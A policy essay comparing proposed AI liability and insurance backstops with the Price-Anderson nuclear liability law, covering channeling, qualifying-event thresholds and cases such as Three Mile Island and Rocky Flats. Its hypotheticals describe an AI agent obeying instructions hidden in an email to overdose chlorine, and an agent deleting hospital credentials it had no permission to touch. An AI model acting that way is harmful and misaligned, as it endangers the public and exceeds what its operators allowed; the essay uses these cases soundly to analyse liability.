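Gregory Allen's CSIS paper focuses on the risk that American businesses will give up on AI because they cannot insure it, more than on the risk of catastrophe. Allen first recommends a national database of AI incidents. Companies could report routine failures anonymously but would be legally required to report severe ones. State and federal officials would then review insurers' AI exclusions and identify what businesses can no longer insure. Governments would also license independent organizations to verify AI systems against agreed standards. Congress would prepare a federal backstop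 but introduce it only in stages, because a program would be "authorized in the dark" if it began before the loss data existed.

Congress did roughly that when it settled on $500 million in 1957. Allen's caution is sensible, but the database may not give Congress the evidence it needs. It would quickly show how often AI systems approve false invoices or invent medical codes, but much less about disasters that might happen once in decades, which are the only kind a backstop would pay for. If Congress waits for evidence about those disasters, it may not get it until one has happened.

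Allen prefers the layered structure of the Price-Anderson Act to the federal terrorism insurance program, which the AIUC report calls a straight subsidy. In his version, developers and insurers would pay first, the industry would fund a second layer, and federal money would come last. He does borrow one feature of the terrorism program, the certified event, in which the Treasury secretary decides whether an attack qualifies. An AI law would have to specify the kinds of model failure that count, a minimum total loss and an official to certify the event. Allen wants Congress to settle these terms in advance because vague ones lead to years of litigation. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion in a dispute about the meaning of an "act of war". They settled only in January 2024, the day before the New Jersey Supreme Court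 was due to hear the case.

CSIS is also the most explicit about where the nuclear comparison fails. A single regulator oversees the small number of commercial reactors, but a faulty AI model could harm thousands of businesses that have no common regulator. Allen concludes that an AI law would need new rules for certifying an event and for dividing the first layer of losses among developers, deployers and the companies between them. He does not propose how to divide those losses, which would probably be the hardest part of the bill to write.

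The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the paper and developed the idea of licensed verification organizations, which the paper recommends. One of Fathom's staff, Bri Treece, co-wrote the AIUC report the paper relies on. The sponsorship is most relevant to the verification proposal. The argument for a backstop is based on the size of the possible losses and would be the same without the sponsorship.

### How the terms compare

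The first row of the table gives the current nuclear law for large reactors. A dash marks a point that the proposal or its abstract leaves open.

| Proposal | Who is liable | For what events | Private cover | Industry pool | Government layer | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | Any responsible firm, but the licensee's cover pays | Nuclear accidents | $500 million | About $15 billion, due after an accident | No fixed sum, only the congressional pledge | About $16.3 billion |
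| Trout | The developer alone, without proof of fault | Critical AI Occurrences | Compulsory, amount open | None required | In a companion paper | Yes, with little value seen in going far above $200 billion |
| Henson | — | Harm from new AI products, as in health care and transport | Insurance with government backing | — | Backs the insurance | — |
| Stetler | — | Recurring and catastrophic losses from frontier AI | Compulsory for frontier developers | Pays recurring, smaller losses | Reinsures catastrophic losses | — |
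| Trout and colleagues | The developer alone, for certain catastrophic harms | Disasters too large for private insurers | First layer | A mutual of frontier developers | Everything above the private layers | — |
| CSIS | Whoever existing law makes liable | Certified failures of widely used models | First layer | Second layer, which the industry funds | Above the industry's layer | — |

The proposals depart most from the nuclear law in the government column. Trout and colleagues describe the Act as having a third layer paid by the government, and CSIS likewise has the federal government backing the other two layers. The government stopped providing that layer for large reactors in 1982. Both proposals would therefore commit the government to helping AI companies and their victims more than it helps the nuclear industry, while presenting the Act as the model.

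With the caps missing, the federal share has no limit, because the government would pay whatever the private layers do not and no law would limit what the liable company owes. A sponsor of an AI bill would have to cap the federal share, the company's liability or both, and so far only Trout's 2024 paper has discussed where to set a cap.

### The objection that the market will cope

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, leading scholars of insurance law, think the worry behind these proposals is mistaken. They predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that fears about insuring AI liability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already cover much of this liability without mentioning AI, and insurers have begun to sell policies that cover AI expressly. They point out that cyber insurance also started small and is now a $16.6 billion business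 in the United States. They advise courts to consider AI liability one category at a time, so that trouble in insuring one kind of harm does not distort the law on another.

The advice fits the current market. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and sets of exclusions. It found that insurers expressly cover some losses, may owe others under older policies and are excluding the rest. "AI risk" is therefore too broad a category to call insurable or uninsurable.

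Some evidence contradicts the prediction. Abraham and Sharkey posted a first version of the essay in November 2025, before standard exclusions for generative AI became available to American insurers in January 2026 and before state commissioners approved most of the requests to use them. The essay's argument relies partly on older policies, which may cover less with each renewal.

Replying in the CSIS paper, Allen accepts that several insurers began to write policies that expressly cover AI in 2025 and 2026 without federal help, though with low limits. But cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and he thinks better data and verification could bring an AI insurance market years or even decades sooner. He argues that if the optimists are right, the backstop would never trigger and so would cost nothing.

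Without a disaster, a federal backstop would pay no claims, but the promise of federal money could still create moral hazard, as Holifield warned in 1956. The AIUC report cites evidence of this in the terrorism insurance program, and Allen repeats it. Fees or safety conditions could offset the effect, but the backstop would then have costs even if no disaster occurred.

Trout and colleagues agree with Abraham and Sharkey that private insurers can handle everyday AI losses, such as leaked data, bad financial advice and deleted code. Their remaining dispute is about disasters above roughly $50 billion. The growth of cyber insurance is poor evidence about losses that large, because a single $100 billion loss would be six times the size of the entire American cyber insurance business.

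## Channeling: directing every claim to one payer

Two of the AI proposals would let the victims of a catastrophe sue only the developer. Trout writes that this mirrors the nuclear precedent, which is true of the law in most countries with nuclear power but not of the American rule.

Most of those countries use legal channeling, in which only the plant's operator can be held liable. The rule spread through the Paris Convention of 1960, whose members are mostly in western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to countries anywhere. The United States joined neither treaty. The Price-Anderson Act uses economic channeling, in which other firms can be found liable but the operator's cover pays for them too.

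### One faulty valve under both systems

Suppose a valve fails at a reactor because its manufacturer used the wrong steel. Radioactive steam escapes, and a neighboring farmer loses $2 million in land and crops.

Under the Paris or Vienna convention, the farmer can claim only against the operator and does not have to prove carelessness. A court would dismiss a suit against the valve manufacturer even if everyone agreed that the steel was bad. The operator's insurer pays the $2 million, and the operator can recover it from the manufacturer only if their written contract allows that. Japanese law takes the same approach, and Mondaq's *Nuclear Liability Caps in Japan* describes the operator's liability there as "exclusive and absolute".

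In the United States, the farmer can sue the manufacturer, the licensee or both. To win against the manufacturer, the farmer must satisfy state law, for example by proving that the valve was defective. The licensee's primary insurance then pays the judgment, and the industry pool pays if the accident's total losses exceed that insurance. This works because the Act's financial protection covers the licensee and anyone else who may be liable for the accident, which lawyers call omnibus coverage. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Inquiry on Preparation of Report to Congress* (2021) describes the same coverage in the indemnity the department gives its contractors. Brown counts omnibus coverage among the Act's benefits to the public because it allows claims to be handled in a more unified way.

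Up to the liability cap, the valve manufacturer pays nothing under either system. In the United States, however, it may have to appear in court and hand over its records, and a jury may find that its steel caused the accident. Economic channeling therefore takes longer and costs more in legal fees, but it gives the public a better chance of learning who was at fault.

Congress chose this arrangement mainly to leave state law alone. The committee behind the 1957 Act wrote that state law established the rights of injured people and that the Act would not interfere until damages were likely to exceed the available money. In 1966 the committee expected great opposition to replacing state claims with a single federal one, so it rejected that suggestion.

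Omnibus coverage also weakens Trout's argument that exclusive liability makes insurance cheaper. The Act achieves the same saving with a single policy that covers everyone, and victims can still sue the firm they think is responsible.

### What state law still decides

Until 1988, people injured by radiation had to sue under state law. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, more than 3,000 claimants brought over 150 cases in state and federal courts. Congress responded with the "public liability action", a federal claim that covers any suit over what the Act calls a nuclear incident. The federal court in the district where the accident happened can hear all of these suits.

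That court applies the law of the state where the accident happened, except where it conflicts with the Act. *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (Sauer, Gustafson and colleagues, 2026) gives the Justice Department's view that state law determines which kinds of claim are available, such as negligence, and what a victim must prove for each. State law may also set the test for causation and the deadline for suing. Two farmers with identical losses in different states might therefore have to prove different things.

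The Supreme Court's *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984) shows how far state law could reach before the 1988 change. Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at an Oklahoma plant where Kerr-McGee made plutonium fuel. In November 1974, monitors found plutonium on her body on three successive days, and then in her apartment. She died in an unrelated car accident the following week, and her father sued under Oklahoma law. A jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. Price-Anderson did not apply because the NRC only began requiring plutonium processors to carry insurance in 1977.

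Kerr-McGee argued that the punitive award was a form of safety regulation, which Congress had reserved for the federal government. Five of the nine justices disagreed, finding that Congress had always assumed injured people could sue under state law, even though a large award might push a company to follow state standards as well as federal ones. Justice Harry Blackmun pointed out in dissent that Congress had kept the states out of nuclear safety because they lacked the expertise. But the decision let a jury penalize a company for procedures the jury considered inadequate. AI developers could make the same complaint about a jury deciding how a model should have been trained.

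In 1988 Congress banned punitive damages against anyone whose damages the federal government has agreed to pay. As written, the ban protects the Department of Energy's contractors and the owners of small reactors, but not the owners of large commercial plants, who no longer have federal indemnity.

The litigation over Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant sixteen miles from Denver, tested what happens when harm falls outside the Act's definitions. Dow and then Rockwell ran the plant for the government. In 1989 FBI agents raided it and found that workers had mishandled radioactive waste for years. The neighbors' property lost value and they sued. After fifteen years of preparation, a jury found for them. The trial court approved about $177 million in compensation, $200 million in punitive damages and $549 million in interest.

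The companies appealed, arguing that the jury had received too loose a definition of a nuclear incident. They said contamination and lower property prices were not enough, and that the neighbors had to prove physical damage or the loss of a particular use of their land. The companies won in 2010. The neighbors then stopped claiming that there had been a nuclear incident and sought judgment under Colorado nuisance law, which protects people's use and enjoyment of their land. The companies replied that anyone who alleged a nuclear incident and failed to prove it could recover nothing.

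In *Cook v. Rockwell International Corporation*, Gorsuch (2015) rejected that argument, writing for the federal appeals court in Denver. The Act did not expressly bar ordinary state claims over lesser events, and he saw no reason why Congress would guarantee payment for large accidents but forbid it for small ones. The full $926 million award was only about 7 percent of the contractors' liability cap at the time. The appeals court for Texas and neighboring states had earlier reached the opposite conclusion.

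An AI law would have a similar boundary. Under Trout's scheme, victims could sue only the developer if an event counted as a Critical AI Occurrence. Otherwise, they could sue any firm involved. Each side would argue for whichever classification helped it, and might switch positions as the case went on, as both sides did in the Rocky Flats case, which was 25 years old when Gorsuch ruled.

Courts also disagree about how careful a nuclear company has to be. Three federal appeals courts hold that a company has done its legal duty if it meets federal radiation limits. The appeals court covering Missouri, however, let two sisters rely on that state's standards as well as federal ones. The sisters have blood cancer and blame radioactive waste stored near their homes in St. Louis. Sauer and colleagues called the ruling wrong but advised the Supreme Court to wait until other courts had considered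 the question. The justices declined to hear the case on May 18, 2026 (Nuclear News, *Supreme Court declines to hear case involving St. Louis contamination*, 2026). The National Law Review concludes that a licensee's exposure to liability now depends partly on location.

The problem would be worse for AI. Nuclear companies in the three more favorable regions can cite a numerical federal limit on radiation. Congress has set no comparable standard for frontier models, so state law would decide in every case how much care was enough. The St. Louis litigation also has not settled which standard applies to defendants that never held a federal licence. A law that licensed only AI developers would raise the same question about everyone else who handled the model.

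### Accidents and lenders across borders

One country's channeling rules do not bind another country's courts. Someone living across the border from a damaged reactor could sue at home, where the judge might allow a claim against the valve manufacturer and ignore the operator's liability cap.

The Convention on Supplementary Compensation, whose members include the United States and Japan, has been in force since 2015. It gives sole jurisdiction to the courts of the member country where the accident happens, and members contribute to an extra fund if the damage exceeds a set amount. It generally requires legal channeling, but a special clause lets the United States keep its own system.

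Japan still worries about American liability law despite joining the same convention. In March 2026 it agreed to put $40 billion into small modular reactors in Tennessee and Alabama, part of a $550 billion investment pledge it made in return for lower American tariffs. On July 23 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the talks, reported that the reactor project had stalled because Japan feared having to pay for an accident, according to a report by China's state news agency (郭 2026, *担心被“追责” 日本对美核电投资陷僵局*).

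The US Commerce Department had orally assured the state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation and other lenders that they would not be liable. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a department official told the Financial Times that the department's lawyers had also given Japanese officials a written presentation explaining why. Japan wanted a legally binding promise, which the newspaper's sources said could take months or years to arrange. In October, *La palabra dada y la letra escrita* (Tenembaum, 2026), an Argentine magazine column, still described the project as held up.

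Nuclear Engineering International explains the dispute by contrasting Japan, where operators bear the liability, with the United States, where it says financial responsibility is spread across more parties. More parties can be sued in the United States, but the contrast is misleading about who pays. A bank that only lends money to a plant would rarely be liable for an accident under state law. If a court did hold it liable, the licensee's insurance and the industry pool would pay, and the liability cap would apply. The U.S. Code defines financial protection under the Act to include the cost of defending claims.

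The lenders would still face some risk. Plaintiffs could name them in a lawsuit, and a claim like the one over Rocky Flats might fall outside the Act. The Act also would not repay a loan if an accident destroyed the plant. Legal channeling would remove the risk of being sued for claims within its scope, which may explain why lenders used to the Japanese rule find American assurances inadequate.

AI companies and their backers would have less protection abroad than nuclear firms do. An American model may have users in many countries, and no treaty gives one country's courts sole power over claims for harm the model causes. Even if Congress made developers exclusively liable, a foreign court could still order a cloud company to pay from its assets in that country.

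### An AI accident with six possible defendants

Suppose a water company lets an AI agent run its treatment plants, including the chemical dosing. A frontier developer trained the underlying model on one company's chips in another company's data centers. A small software firm then fine-tuned the model (trained it further for a particular job) and accidentally made it more willing to follow dangerous instructions. A criminal hides instructions in an email that the agent reads, and the agent adds far too much chlorine to the water of several cities, causing $3 billion in losses.

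Under ordinary liability law, the victims could try to sue all six parties. The chip maker would have the best defense, since it sold general-purpose hardware and had no say in how the model behaved. The cloud host knew its customer's identity and how much computing power the customer used, but may have had no right to inspect the model. The developer could have trained the model to ignore instructions hidden in emails. The fine-tuner could have repeated the developer's safety tests after changing the model, and the water company could have required an employee to approve any large change in dosing. The criminal is the most blameworthy, but the police may never find them, and they probably could not pay.

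With legal channeling, the developer would owe everything up to any cap, and a court would dismiss the claims against the other companies. Victims would have a simpler case but might recover much less. If they lost $3 billion and the developer had only $300 million of insurance, about what OpenAI reportedly carries, and no other assets, they would recover a tenth of their losses. The cloud host, perhaps one of the richest companies in the world, would owe nothing. Exclusive liability is therefore bad for victims unless the law first ensures that the developer can pay. The AI LEAD Act's solvency test for dismissing deployers addresses part of this problem.

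With economic channeling, the victims could still sue the fine-tuner or the water company, and the developer's insurance would pay for whichever one lost. Congress would have to decide whether victims could pursue the other companies' own assets if that insurance ran out. The nuclear law does not allow this above the cap. Allowing it for AI would give victims of a poorly insured developer a better chance of full payment, but the other companies would have to keep buying their own insurance.

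Under economic channeling, the developer's insurer would face a harder task than a nuclear insurer does. A reactor has one operator, which knows its main suppliers and can inspect their work, whereas a popular model may have thousands of deployers, and the insurer would cover mistakes by companies it had never examined. Congress would also have to decide whether the policy covered criminals, because the Price-Anderson Act covers any person who may be liable, and a literal reading could include a saboteur.

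### Who can prevent harm most cheaply

The usual case for making the developer liable is that it can prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else. The studies Trout cites for this find that an AI system's operator can do less to prevent harm as the system becomes more autonomous and as the gap between the operator's and the developer's knowledge of it widens. Both conditions describe frontier models well. A water company cannot see why a model obeys a hidden instruction, and it could not retrain the model even if it knew. The developer can fix the flaw for all its customers at once.

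This research is largely theoretical and deals with everyday losses, such as those in medicine, rather than catastrophes. Trout goes beyond this research when he claims that developers are even more clearly the right party to hold liable for catastrophic harm. According to the studies, greater liability for developers might also slow the adoption of safer technology, though the size of that effect is uncertain.

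The water company example also shows why the developer is not always the party that can prevent harm most cheaply. Suppose that requiring an employee to approve dosing changes would cost $50,000 a year and reduce the yearly chance of a $3 billion accident by one in 10,000. The precaution is worth taking because it would save an expected $300,000 a year. If the water company would owe the damages and could pay them, it has a financial reason to hire the employee. If the developer or its insurer would pay instead, the water company bears the cost of the precaution while someone else gets most of the benefit.

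This is the main objection to both forms of channeling. Under economic channeling, the careless company can still face a lawsuit and bad publicity, but it doesn't pay the damages. The nuclear industry can tolerate this partly because the licensee selects the suppliers and a federal regulator checks its plant. The licensee can reject a bad valve before the reactor starts. An AI developer can set terms of use and cut off customers who break them, but it cannot inspect every treatment plant that uses its model.

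Contracts could restore some of the lost incentive. The treaties let a nuclear operator recover its payments from a supplier that agreed to this in writing, and an AI law could allow developers similar agreements. The developer in the example could then offer the water company a choice between approving dosing changes and repaying part of any damages. A law could also make deployers pay the first part of each loss, up to an amount they could afford. The water company would then have money at stake, while victims would still have a single source of payment for the rest. Either approach would work best for large business customers, because a small fine-tuner may have too little money to pay.

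### When the developer no longer controls the model

Deliberate misuse is the easiest of the hard cases to compare with nuclear law. A nuclear operator generally pays for damage that a saboteur or terrorist causes at its plant. The Paris and Vienna conventions excuse it only for armed conflict, civil war and similar events, and Price-Anderson excludes claims arising from an act of war. The argument for making the operator pay for sabotage is that it controls the fences, guards and access to the reactor. A developer that runs its model on its own servers has some comparable controls, since it can check who its customers are, refuse requests and close accounts.

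Causation is much harder to establish with AI, however. If a saboteur blows up a reactor, nobody doubts that the reactor's radiation hurt the neighbors. If a criminal uses a model to plan an attack on a hospital, the model may have supplied the decisive step or only saved an hour of searching online. Even under strict liability, the victim has to prove that the model contributed to the harm. A law that channeled every crime involving AI to developers would make them insurers against crime in general. A law that applied only when the model gave the criminal substantial help would be fairer, but the parties would argue at length over what counted as substantial.

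The war exception would also be harder to apply, because a foreign government's hackers might use a model anonymously. A developer would have a strong reason to blame a hostile state, a claim that victims would have an equally strong reason to dispute.

Theft raises a different problem, because the developer may have lost all control long before the harm occurs. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that nuclear operators are liable for harm by third parties if their security was inadequate, and that AI companies should likewise be responsible for misuse of their systems. It cites no law or case for the nuclear rule. The original Vienna Convention went further, making operators liable for damage from stolen nuclear material for up to twenty years after the theft, even if their security had been adequate.

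Silkwood's case is closer to the rule that Kierans and colleagues describe. Kerr-McGee accepted that the plutonium in the apartment came from its plant but alleged that Silkwood had taken it herself to embarrass the company. The jury rejected that allegation and found that Kerr-McGee had negligently let the plutonium escape, though nobody established how it had left the plant. The company was therefore liable, even though the neighbors of a more careful plant might never have learned of a leak.

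A good argument for a similar rule for stolen AI models is that only the developer can protect a model's weights, the files that contain it, before they are stolen. But nuclear material is much easier to track. Inspectors compared what Kerr-McGee had received with what it still held, and found 4.4 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for between 1972 and 1976, slightly more than the rules allowed. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice. The thief can also make more copies, and each may remain usable for years. Developers and their insurers would want a time limit on liability like the one in the Vienna Convention, but victims of an attack after that limit would have nobody to sue who could pay.

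Openly released weights have no good nuclear equivalent. Under the treaties, one operator can transfer nuclear material to another, which takes over the liability by written contract. A developer that publishes its weights gives them to anyone who wants a copy, including people it could never identify. It cannot withdraw the weights afterward or charge later users for insurance. The Future of Life Institute's model bill has its own rule for open releases.

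Keeping the developer liable for every later use would make it consider those uses before release, which is its last chance to prevent them. It would also discourage the release of useful models, because a company would owe damages for harm caused by any number of strangers who paid it nothing. Moving liability to whoever modifies or hosts the model would put it on someone who can still take precautions. But many modifiers and hosts could not pay a judgment, and a criminal running the model on private hardware would be both user and host. A compromise would hold the original developer liable for dangerous abilities the model had at release, and later parties for those they added. Test records from the time of release would then be important evidence.

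Some accidents will involve models from several developers. One company's model might write faulty control software for a power grid, which a second company's model approves and a third company's agent installs. Making "the developer" exclusively liable does not identify which of the three pays. Under the nuclear treaties, if several operators are liable and nobody can reasonably separate the damage each caused, a victim can collect the full amount from any of them. If the same rule applied here and the power failure caused $900 million in damage, the victims could claim all of it from the richest developer, which would have to seek contributions from the other two.

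Nuclear operators seldom need this rule because one operator's reactor does not run another's equipment. AI developers might need it often, and the richest developer would pay for accidents in which its model played a minor part. A common fund would avoid this by paying the victims first and leaving the developers to divide the cost among themselves.

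## Extraordinary nuclear occurrences and waived defenses

Channeling determines who pays, but victims must first win their cases. In 1966 Congress worried that victims had to prove carelessness, that deadlines for suing differed between states, and that valid claims might be tied up in court for years, according to Brown's legislative history (posted online by the Department of Energy, 2021).

After rejecting a single federal claim, Congress used contracts instead. *Public Law 89-645* (1966) allowed the AEC to write waivers into its indemnity agreements with licensees and contractors, and to require the same waivers in their insurance policies. By signing, a company promised not to use certain defenses against the victims of an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Victims could enforce that promise in court even though they had not signed the contract.

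This left state law in place, but under the U.S. Code the waivers do not apply to any part of a claim that falls outside the insurance or indemnity contracts or exceeds the liability cap.

### What a defendant gives up

Suppose a reactor releases a large amount of radiation, and nine years later a woman who lives nearby learns that she has thyroid cancer. If the regulator has determined that the release was an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, she does not have to prove that the operator was careless. The operator cannot argue that she accepted the risk by buying a house near a reactor, or that she carelessly drove toward the plant during the release. It also cannot blame an unforeseeable outside event, such as a plane crash. A city or charity that owns the plant cannot claim the immunity from lawsuits that some states give such bodies.

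The operator also waives any defense based on a state deadline for suing, provided the plaintiff sues within three years of when she knew, or reasonably could have known, about her illness and its cause. Under the 1966 law, this protection ended ten years after the accident, which would have left her only one year to sue. Congress extended the limit to twenty years in 1975, and the current law has no outer limit.

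The operator keeps a few defenses. It can argue that a claimant failed to take reasonable steps to limit the damage, for example by refusing treatment. The waivers also don't apply to claimants who injure themselves on purpose or who intentionally and wrongfully cause the accident.

The waivers would spare her an argument about how the operator ran its plant. But she must still prove that she was harmed, that the accident caused the harm and how much she lost, according to *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, in the Code of Federal Regulations. Causation would be the hardest to prove, because people who have never lived near a reactor also get thyroid cancer. She would need an estimate of her dose and an expert to testify how much that dose raised her risk.

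### The release test and the damage test

The 1966 law defines an extraordinary nuclear occurrence as a release of radioactive material or radiation that is substantial outside the plant's site and has caused or will probably cause substantial damage there. In 1968 the AEC set numerical thresholds for both the release and the damage. The doses are in rem, a unit of radiation dose to the body.

| Test | What the regulator measures | Threshold |
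|---|---|---|
| Release (10 CFR 140.84): either is enough | Dose to a person off site | More than 20 rem to the whole body or bone marrow, 30 to the thyroid or most other organs, or 60 to the skin |
| | Contamination of land off site | At least 100 square meters above set levels, such as 4 millirads an hour of beta or gamma radiation |
| Damage (10 CFR 140.85): any one is enough | Deaths and hospital admissions within 30 days | Five people with clinical evidence of injury from the material |
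| | Largest loss to one person | $2.5 million |
| | Total loss | $5 million |
| | Losses spread over many people | $5,000 each for 50 people, and $1 million in total |

The contamination limits are ten times higher for land the operator owns or leases next to the plant. For a transport accident, contamination of any offsite property is enough, however small the area.

The release test is meant to identify exceptional events. Its thresholds are far above the limits for normal operation, and the regulation states repeatedly that they do not mark the dose at which people get hurt. The test can be met even if nobody received the dose, as long as someone off site "could have been" exposed to it. The damage test, by contrast, requires losses that have happened or probably will. These include the cost of cleaning up property, the loss of its use, and the cost of precautions such as evacuation.

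The dollar thresholds have not changed since 1968, so inflation has made them easier to meet every year. Inflation does not affect the dose thresholds, which are now much harder to meet than the dollar thresholds.

The NRC, which took over this job from the AEC, can open a case itself, and anyone affected, the licensee or its insurer can petition for one. The Department of Energy decides for its own contractors. If the NRC lacks enough information seven days after it learns of an event, it publishes a notice asking for evidence. It then has 90 days to decide, though it can give itself more time. If it does nothing, the event does not qualify as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The 1966 law makes the decision final and bars any court or other official from reviewing it.

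### Three Mile Island

Brown reported in 2021 that the government had made only one such determination. It concerned the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, which wrecked the reactor and led to a partial evacuation of the area. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened the case that July, and residents filed their own petition two days after the public notice. A staff panel held a hearing in Harrisburg, where seven people spoke, and reported at the end of December. The NRC issued its *Determination* (1980) on April 16, more than a year after the accident.

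On the release test, the staff made assumptions that favored the victims. They imagined a person who always moved to wherever the radiation was highest during the 43 days of releases. They added a generous margin for measurement error and did not correct for the dosimeters' tendency to read too high. Even so, the highest whole-body dose they could derive from the measurements was about 1.4 rem, 14 times below the threshold. The skin dose was 6.6 times below its threshold. Calculations from the estimated releases put ground contamination between about six and several hundred times below the threshold, depending on the type of radiation. The largest dose any real person received was probably about 0.075 rem.

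Lawyers for the residents proposed a different hypothetical victim, a small child at the plant's boundary who stayed downwind throughout the releases. They argued that the dose to the child's thyroid would meet the threshold. The NRC refused to base its decision on such an unrealistic scenario. The staff's wandering adult was also unrealistic, but the NRC had accepted that scenario only as an upper bound, to show that no real person could have received a substantial dose.

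The NRC made no finding on the damage test. The residents claimed for mental suffering, lower property values and lost business. These losses were hard to estimate before a trial, and the NRC doubted that Congress had meant to count losses that radiation had not directly caused. The total was probably well over the $5 million threshold. By 2000, insurers had paid more than $70 million in damages and expenses, mostly because of the evacuation.

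The 1968 regulation rested on the assumption that an accident could hardly meet the damage test without also meeting the release test. Three Mile Island disproved this, because fear of a larger release can lead people to evacuate and incur losses even when the actual release is small. The NRC acknowledged this in 1980 and said that the definition needed to be reexamined. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky thought the criteria reflected an outdated and overly lax view of acceptable radiation doses.

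With no finding, the victims had to sue without the waivers. In 1996, a federal appeals court applied Pennsylvania's two-year deadline to throw out the claims of 42 people who had sued in Mississippi, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *In re TMI* (1996). A finding in 1980 might have saved some of those claims, depending on when each person learned of the injury and its cause. The courts also spent years considering how careful the operator should have been. In 1995, some two thousand claims were still stuck while judges tried to assemble a standard from federal regulations, according to the legal commentary *Regulating the Standard of Care Owed to the Public During an Emergency* (1995). The waivers would have made that question irrelevant, but the radiation doses were so low that it would still have been hard to prove the accident caused anyone's illness.

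### Are the thresholds too high?

Critics thought the Three Mile Island accident showed that the definition of an extraordinary nuclear occurrence did not work. Tousley (1981), in *Abolishing the "Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence" Threshold of the Price-Anderson Act*, concluded that Congress should drop the threshold. The consumer group Public Citizen had already petitioned the NRC in July 1979, on behalf of five residents of nearby Middletown, to loosen the criteria regardless of its decision on the accident.

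In 1985 the NRC proposed three ways to change the criteria for an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Two would have cut the whole-body dose threshold from 20 rem to 5 rem and measured damage by things officials could count quickly, such as the number of people evacuated or out of work. The third would have replaced the dose and damage tests with a single test based on radiation and contamination levels. Of the ten commenters who took a position on changing the criteria, eight opposed it, many of them utilities or their lawyers. Two state agencies, from Illinois and Mississippi, supported it.

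The NRC dropped all three options fifteen years later, in *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000). Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) attacked the delay, although in 1980 the NRC had answered the part of the petition about Three Mile Island.

The NRC had good reason to reject the single test, since the law requires findings on both release and damage. Its reason for keeping the 20 rem threshold was weaker: a release could count as substantial at 5 rem without making anyone detectably ill. But under the NRC's own regulation, the thresholds are not meant to mark the level at which people are hurt. The 1985 proposal had also associated symptoms of radiation sickness with doses of about 100 rads, roughly 100 rem for most of the radiation from such an accident, so the same objection applies to much of the range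 above 20 rem.

A lower dose threshold would have done little for the people around Three Mile Island. The staff's worst case of 1.4 rem would still have been below a 5 rem threshold. Residents' losses came mainly from the evacuation, and no radiation threshold can measure those losses.

### A qualifying event for AI

An AI law with a similar trigger would need to define which events qualify. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how liability should vary with severity. Tran classes reactor accidents as risks with fairly simple causes and long-lasting effects, whereas harm from AI can be simple or complex, and sudden or slow, so one definition is unlikely to suit all of it. Trout's Critical AI Occurrence includes near misses and has no set thresholds.

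If Congress copied the nuclear structure, an event would have to meet two tests to qualify as extraordinary. First, a frontier model, acting without authorization, would have to stop an essential service at ten or more sites for at least twelve hours. Second, the event would have to kill or hospitalize five people within 30 days, or cause $50 million of losses to people other than the developer and the deployer. The $50 million is roughly the nuclear rule's $5 million adjusted for inflation since 1968, and the other numbers are only illustrations.

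Suppose a software company uses an AI agent to install updates at 40 hospitals in six states. One update fails, and while trying to repair it, the agent deletes credentials it had no permission to touch. Staff need those credentials to open patient records and order drugs, and 31 of the hospitals lose these systems for 36 hours. Ambulances have to take patients elsewhere, some patients die, and the hospitals lose $90 million.

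The event easily passes the test for sites and hours, and anyone can check those numbers by calling the hospitals, but they don't establish that the AI was responsible. If instruments outside a reactor's fence detect a sharp rise in radiation during an accident, the plant is almost certainly the source, and at Three Mile Island the staff could compare data from the utility, the state and several federal agencies. An outage looks much the same whether an agent, a faulty update or a technician's mistake caused it. The developer and the software company hold the logs that would settle the cause, and they might want different answers.

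Measures of the model itself, such as its score on a hacking test or the computing power used to train it, would not fill this gap because they indicate only what the model might be able to do. Similarly, a reactor's fuel inventory is useful for planning but does not show how much radiation escaped on a particular day. The official who certifies AI events would therefore need the power to demand logs quickly, and developers and deployers would need a legal duty to keep them.

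Financial losses would probably decide whether the damage test is met. The NRC found that even tests for radiation injury were inconclusive, and if a stroke patient dies after a longer ambulance ride, a doctor could not trace any injury to an AI agent. Hospitals can document lost income much sooner. In 2000, the NRC similarly predicted that, for reactors, financial losses would meet the damage test before deaths or injuries did.

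However, the $90 million counts only if the hospitals are not deployers. The software company ran the agent, but the hospitals chose to give it access to their systems. If the certifier treated them as deployers, the event would qualify only if five patients had died or needed hospital care because of the outage. Congress would have to settle in the definition whether hospitals in this position are deployers, because that could determine whether the patients' families have to prove carelessness.

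Slow harm would never qualify. A model that gave slightly worse medical advice to one group of patients for five years might hurt more people than the outage without stopping any service for an hour. Tran lists algorithmic bias, environmental damage and cultural erosion among the gradual harms that are hard to trace to one company. The nuclear definition has the same weakness in a milder form. Congress and the AEC had pictured a sudden, large release, and the NRC had trouble applying their tests to an accident that unfolded over weeks.

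### Near misses and the certifier

If an engineer had stopped the agent after it locked two hospitals out for an hour, at a cost of $300,000, the incident might still qualify under Trout's definition, since the agent could easily have reached all 40. But under the nuclear rule, the waivers apply only if damage has occurred or is probable, even though an exposure that could have happened can satisfy the release test.

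The nuclear approach seems better for deciding lawsuits. The two hospitals have modest losses and can sue under ordinary law. If near misses counted, the certifier would face more disputes like the one over the imaginary child at the plant's boundary. Regulators need to learn about near misses, but a duty to report them would achieve that without changing who wins a lawsuit.

The choice of certifier matters because victims cannot appeal the certifier's decision under the nuclear law. The NRC explained in 1980 that Congress had barred court review partly so that decisions would be quick. Victims of Three Mile Island still waited more than a year for a decision they could not challenge. An AI agency would start with less experience than the NRC and no equivalent of its monitoring data. It might also hesitate to certify an accident involving a model that it had tested and found safe.

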